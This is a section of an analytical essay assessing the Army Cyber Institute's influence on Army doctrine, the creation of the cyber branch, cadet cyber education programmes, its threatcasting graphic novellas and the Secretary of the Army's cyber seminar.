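The institute's clearest route to doctrine is not threatcasting but its official relationship with the Army Cyber Center of Excellence, its partner on the institutional side of the Army. In a strategy covering the years to 2025, the centre described itself, Army Cyber Command and the institute as the "nucleus" of the Army's "Team Cyber", and said that its own activities must complement theirs. The centre is also responsible for reviewing and updating *FM 3-12*, the Army's field manual on cyberspace operations and electromagnetic warfare.

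The centre used that relationship when it asked the institute to help distinguish electromagnetic attacks on enemy equipment, such as jamming a radio, from attacks through computer networks. The two overlap as more equipment becomes both wireless and digital. How an attack is classified can determine who pays for the operation, who is responsible for it and who has the authority to order it. Earlier Army studies had tried to draw the line with tests such as whether the attack ran code on the target or how many machines it passed through, but each difficult case seemed to need another test or term.

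Olson, Catudal and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions*, concluded that no clean line was possible and that trying to draw one would tie commanders' hands. They proposed two tools instead. The first describes a transmission by four layers:

- **Power:** the strength of the signal, as when a jammer drowns out a receiver.
- **Waveform:** the signal's frequency, timing and other physical characteristics.
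- **Protocol:** the rules by which devices exchange information, which an attacker can exploit to knock a device off a Wi-Fi network.
- **Message:** the content, such as a false order or fake readings from a sensor.

The second tool is a set of three questions about risk. Delivery concerns how the attack reaches its target and whether it passes through anyone else's systems. Depth is how far the effects spread. Olson and colleagues compare hitting a tank directly with blowing up the ammunition next to it, an attack with greater depth. Determinism is how much of the outcome is fixed before launch. Jamming is fairly predictable because its effects depend on power, distance and frequency, but a network intrusion usually is not, because the operator has to keep deciding where to go next.

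The main report mentions AI only once, as one of the developments that will speed up the contest between new weapons and countermeasures and push it down to the smallest units. Olson and colleagues did not connect the third question to AI agents, but it would be useful to anyone deciding how much freedom to give one, since an agent that chooses its own route through a network makes the outcome harder to predict.

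This study is better evidence of influence than any trace of threatcasting in the Army's texts. An office responsible for doctrine asked the question. Researchers at the institute, identified by name, answered it on 20 December 2024 and twice recommended that the Army "update doctrine as appropriate". The request shows that the right people knew about the work. It also shows that the centre valued the institute's judgement, which a shared interest in connected devices could not show.

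It does not show that the centre accepted the answer. When Olson and colleagues revised the study in June 2025, they updated its terminology to match the Army's adoption of the word "electromagnetic", so in that case the Army influenced the institute. They also wanted the framework reviewed and validated before anyone wrote it into doctrine. If a later edition of FM 3-12 requires commanders to assess delivery, depth and determinism, that combination of words will be strong evidence of the institute's influence.

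## Evidence from cadet education and cyber leader development

West Point commissions about 1,000 second lieutenants a year, and about 40 of them go into cyber operations, according to *Cyber Initiatives* (2024), a fundraising brochure from the West Point Association of Graduates. Some will serve for decades, so the institute could change the Army by shaping how they think, even if no Army concept or manual cites it. Its staff also helped create the Army's cyber branch.

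### The campaign for a Cyber branch

Army officers belong to branches, such as infantry or artillery, which train them and set out the jobs they need for promotion. Before 2014, most officers who worked on cyber operations belonged to the Signal Corps or Military Intelligence. Col. Gregory Conti, the institute's first director, described how this affected their careers in *The U.S. Army on the Cyber Battlefield*, a December 2014 interview with the West Point Center for Oral History. He joked that the Army's "immune system" killed off its cyber people. An officer could usually get one cyber posting, but a second might end his career because it took him off the expected path.

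TRADOC considered a separate cyber career field in 2009, but its commander, Gen. Martin Dempsey, did not recommend one. *Army Cyber Corps* (Anderson, 2025), by the cyber branch's official historian, traces the case for a separate field to West Point's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, where Conti ran a research centre. In July 2010 Conti and Lt. Col. Jen Easterly published an article on recruiting and keeping cyber specialists in an Army whose culture they called inhospitable. Conti and two of the department's instructors then wrote a full proposal for a new branch, dated 23 November 2013. *Professionalizing the Army's Cyber Officer Force* (Arnold, Harrison and Conti, 2013) laid out an officer's whole career, from university to retirement.

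By then Gen. Robert Cone, Dempsey's successor at TRADOC, had already publicly called for a cyber school and career field, on 20 February 2013, nine months before the date on the proposal. Anderson writes that Cone and the chief of staff, Gen. Raymond Odierno, reached this view over 2012 and 2013, partly because training for the new cyber teams took so long. By the time people finished it, they had often spent more than two years at a post, and their branches then moved them elsewhere.

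Odierno approved the school later in 2013. *Human Resources Command stands up Cyber Branch* (Thomas, 2014) reported that the Army's personnel headquarters set up a provisional Cyber Branch in March 2014 to manage careers. Arnold, Harrison and Conti's *Towards A Career Path in Cyberspace Operations for Army Officers* (2014), a shorter version of the West Point proposal, appeared on 18 August. Three days later the Secretary of the Army, John McHugh, signed the order creating the branch, according to U.S. Army Cyber Command's *Army Cyber Branch celebrates ninth anniversary September 1* (2023). The August article came too late to affect his decision. The 2013 proposal could have shaped the details, but only the 2010 article came early enough to have changed anyone's mind about the principle. Anderson does not connect the 2010 article to Cone or Odierno.

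Lonergan and Snyder (2025), in *Cultural Change in Military Organizations*, give the reformers much more credit. They argue that a small group of "culture entrepreneurs", many of whom taught or did research at West Point, drove the change from below with the help of a few sympathetic generals. Their best argument is a comparison with the other services, which faced the same threats. The Air Force mostly relabelled its communications specialists, and the Navy had no separate cyber career field until Congress intervened almost a decade later. The threat alone therefore cannot explain the Army's choice. But the Army also had Odierno and Cone, generals who agreed with the reformers, and the comparison cannot separate their influence from that of the reformers. Lonergan and Snyder also relied partly on interviews with Conti and Andrew Hall, both former directors of the institute, who would naturally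 remember their own side's part best.

The West Point group's influence is clearest in the cyber branch's insignia. Arnold and Harrison drew a dagger with crossed lightning bolts for the 2013 proposal, and the Army based the official insignia on their design. One of its creators told Lonergan and Snyder that nobody had asked for it. The bolts were meant to resemble the infantry's crossed rifles and the artillery's crossed cannons, and to set cyber apart from the Signal Corps and Military Intelligence, which support other troops. The Army classed cyber with the combat arms, as the group had wanted. However, U.S. Army Cyber Command now says the bolts symbolize the branch's origins in intelligence, security and communications, which is close to the association the designers wanted to avoid.

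The group had less success in shaping officers' careers. Arnold and colleagues wanted most officers to join after three to seven years in the Army, with only a few entering as new lieutenants. Within about two months of McHugh's order, 15 West Point cadets had been accepted straight into the branch. This was closer to the view of Hall, who had wanted lieutenants from the start. Arnold and colleagues also wanted officers to be able to reach colonel while staying technical, but Lonergan and Snyder found that the Army kept its preference for generalists and steered its technically able officers towards command. One recommendation did match what happened. The new branch at first took applications from second lieutenants through colonels, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Cyber branch offers Soldiers new challenges, opportunities* (2014), although a new branch had few other ways to find its colonels.

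It is also debatable how much credit the institute deserves for this. Conti began building it in June 2012 while still running the department's research centre, and it officially opened in October 2014, a month after the branch was created. Both grew out of the same small group at West Point.

### The Cyber Leader Development Program

The 2014 article also recommended a formal programme for future cyber officers, to be developed by West Point, the institute and Cadet Command, which runs officer training at civilian universities. The institute went on to run one called the Cyber Leader Development Program, the name that Arnold and colleagues had used. It is voluntary and requires about 800 hours of activities outside class, according to Finocchiaro (2016), in *U.S. Army's Cyber Leader Development Program (Abstract Only)*. Cadets get a mentor, attend professional conferences and take internships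 with companies and military units.

At first the programme barely reached beyond West Point. Schoka (2016), in *Training Future Cyber Officers*, found that many units of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains cadets at civilian universities, did not know it existed. Of the units at universities with government accreditation in cyber security, he could identify only the University of Cincinnati's as having made the programme work. That summer ROTC chose twelve cadets for its own 12-week cyber internship programme at the National Security Agency, but a backlog of security clearances forced the organisers to send them elsewhere. Some cadets chosen for internships had no interest in cyber operations.

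The institute then opened a summer internship of its own to ROTC cadets. The U.S. Army's *ROTC cadets receive Cyber Defense education at West Point* describes eight weeks of research in teams of three. One team worked on software that detects malware from patterns in the requests a program makes to the operating system. In 2019 another project used wargaming software to test how hacking could help infantry raid a village held by nine enemies. C4ISRNET reported that 20 soldiers without hacking support succeeded in 89 per cent of the simulated raids, eight who could cut the power succeeded in 91 per cent, and eight who could track the enemy's phones succeeded in 96 per cent. Soldiers did not yet have these tools, so the results depend on what the modellers assumed the tools would do.

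Other organisations have since built on the programme. Army Cyber Command's internship for ROTC cadets grew from three cadets in 2019 to 27 cadets from 20 universities in 2025. Alvarez (2025), in *27 Cadets Graduate from ARCYBER Internship Program*, reports that the internship meets the final requirement of the institute's programme. It also lets cadets earn a code on their records that highlights their cyber experience when the Army assigns them to branches. This is adoption of the institute's programme, although Army Cyber Command does much of the work, including supplying the officers whom the interns shadow.

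The programme has also spread to the senior military colleges, six institutions outside the service academies that train students in a military setting. Texas A&M, one of the six, traces its version to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019. Norwich University's *The Department of Defense Cyber Institute* describes its courses as built on the programme's framework. In January 2018, months before Congress passed the act, Hall and Lt. Col. Terence Kelley called these colleges a key partner in the programme (The Washington Times, 2018). The dates fit and the name is distinctive, so there is little doubt that the model came from West Point. Neither college addresses whether anyone at the institute suggested the law.

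### What the academic departments do

Beum writes that the instructors the institute supplies to West Point's academic departments influence the curriculum. But she does not give the number of instructors or courses, and the departments run the degrees.

The Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, rather than the institute, also leads the cadet cyber team. The team has two halves of about 20 cadets each. One attacks and defends networks in about eight competitions a year. The other enters six or seven policy contests, in which cadets brief judges on a fictional international crisis and revise their advice as the crisis develops. Hall and Kelley claimed in 2018 that West Point had won the National Security Agency's annual exercise as often as all other teams combined. The department probably deserves more credit for that record than the institute does.

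The same caution applies to AI, because if West Point's graduates turn out to handle it well, the faculty will deserve most of the credit. When Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber advisor, visited in September 2025, his trip went beyond the institute. He ran with the cyber team, spoke in several classes and heard about drones and cadet projects from the engineering departments. Minton quotes the dean, Brig. Gen. Shane Reeves, on how West Point was making its cadets "AI-enabled". Reeves credited changes to the curriculum and West Point Werx, a hub where cadets and faculty build prototypes with companies. The institute's director mentioned AI as a field in which it could help the Army, not as something it taught.

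### The graphic novellas

The institute's most direct attempt to teach threatcasting's lessons to ordinary soldiers was a series of short graphic novels by Brian David Johnson. The first four were out by April 2018, when *Unfunny comics* (Crowder, 2018) described them as aimed at soldiers, especially young ones. One threat they portray is terrorists getting into military logistics systems, which is similar to the threats involving the port and the milk orders in the 2016 workshop.

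In the Army Cyber Institute's later *1000 Cuts* (2019), a foreign criminal organisation's cyberattacks on soldiers and their families distract a deployed unit so badly that it is open to physical attack. *Invisible Force*, announced in ASU News' *Army Cyber Institute graphic novel uses ASU Threatcasting Lab* (2020), is set in 2030 and shows a fictional country, Donovia, using AI against its enemies.

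The notes to readers suggest that the institute also had more senior people in mind. In the Army Cyber Institute's *Dark Hammer* (2019), Lt. Col. Natalie Vanatta argues that cyber and electronic warfare must become "just another option" for commanders. In the institute's *Silent Ruin* (2019), she asks readers how they are helping or hindering military innovation, over which a private has little influence.

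Lt. Col. Robert Ross, who led the threatcasting project, said that technical reports did not get through to the people the institute wanted to influence. Suits (2019), in *New graphic novellas to educate Soldiers, families on future cyber threats*, places the graphic novellas in an Army tradition of comics that goes back to the Second World War and includes a Vietnam-era comic on looking after weapons. A sergeant can check whether a soldier who has read a comic like that now cleans a rifle properly. The novellas are meant to raise awareness, which is much harder to check, and *1000 Cuts* would be easier to judge if it had been designed to change a specific behavior, such as how families secure their phones.

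Neither Suits nor Crowder names a course that assigned the novellas. Instructors may well have used them, since anyone could download them free without reporting it. In January 2022 the institute advertised for a contractor to produce more, covering weapons of mass destruction as well as cyber threats. The aim, according to Breaking Defense (2022), was to "generate conversation". The institute evidently thought the format was working, but download figures, a syllabus or a survey of readers would be better evidence.

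### The Secretary of the Army's seminar

The principal cyber advisor's office and Army Cyber Command created the Cyber Strategic Seminar in 2023 to develop and keep promising soldiers and civilians already in the Army, from sergeants to majors. *First annual cyber seminar to help recruit and retain talent* (Lacdan, 2023) described a plan for 12 participants to meet officials, academics and executives, and brief senior leaders at the end. Maj. Nick Starck of the institute was in the first cohort, according to *Army cyber seminar helps identify talent, build leaders* (Lacdan, 2024).

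The institute gained a formal role with the third cohort, which first met on 12 January 2026. Godwin and Lott (2026), in *Secretary of the Army's Cyber Strategic Seminar examines cyber policy*, report that each member will write a research paper on one of the advisor's priority areas in partnership with the institute. Lacdan's articles on the first cohort do not mention research papers, and neither does the U.S. Army's *Army's Cyber Strategic Seminar application now open* (2025), a call for applicants to the third cohort that mentions the second cohort only in photo captions. Earlier members may still have written papers for internal use.

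The arrangement gives the institute unusually direct access to a decision maker, because Pugh's office both sets the subjects and runs the seminar. It also makes the institute's influence harder to demonstrate. If a paper on AI recommends something Pugh already favours, and he then does it, the institute may only have helped a captain write up Pugh's view. A paper that changed his mind would be much better evidence. The seminar lasts a year, so it is too early to expect any result from the third cohort's papers.

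### Is education the institute's deepest influence?

The institute has plausibly influenced the Army more through the people it trains than through its reports. The Cyber Leader Development Program has spread further than threatcasting, and its 800 hours far exceed the length of a two-day workshop. But the available figures count participants, internships and hours, which measure effort. Schoka called the programme "proven", but neither Schoka nor Hall and Kelley gave data on how its graduates performed or cited an evaluation.

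The commissioning figures do not show what effect the programme had. Forty lieutenants a year is about 4 per cent of a West Point class, but that number does not show how many completed the programme or would have chosen cyber anyway. Cadets who volunteer for 800 extra hours are probably keener and more able than their classmates to begin with, so they would be likely to do well even if the programme taught them nothing.

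A fair test would need a comparison group. ROTC universities joined the programme gradually, so the Army could compare cyber officers from the same university before and after it joined, and see whether those who took part did better at the Cyber School, stayed longer or reached more senior posts. The groups would be small, so the Army would have to pool several years of records. It would also have to decide what a good cyber officer is. Conti said in 2014 that the institute was still researching this, because the Army could not go on relying on "we'll know it when we see it".

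Even a good result would not show whether these officers changed the Army's thinking. To learn that, researchers would have to follow them into staff and command jobs and find out whether they used what they had learned. Many may never reach those jobs. Lonergan and Snyder report that the Army has trouble keeping its cyber specialists and putting technical experts in charge. Hall and Kelley saw some value in students who finish the programme without joining the military, because they strengthen the national workforce, but those students do little to change the Army.
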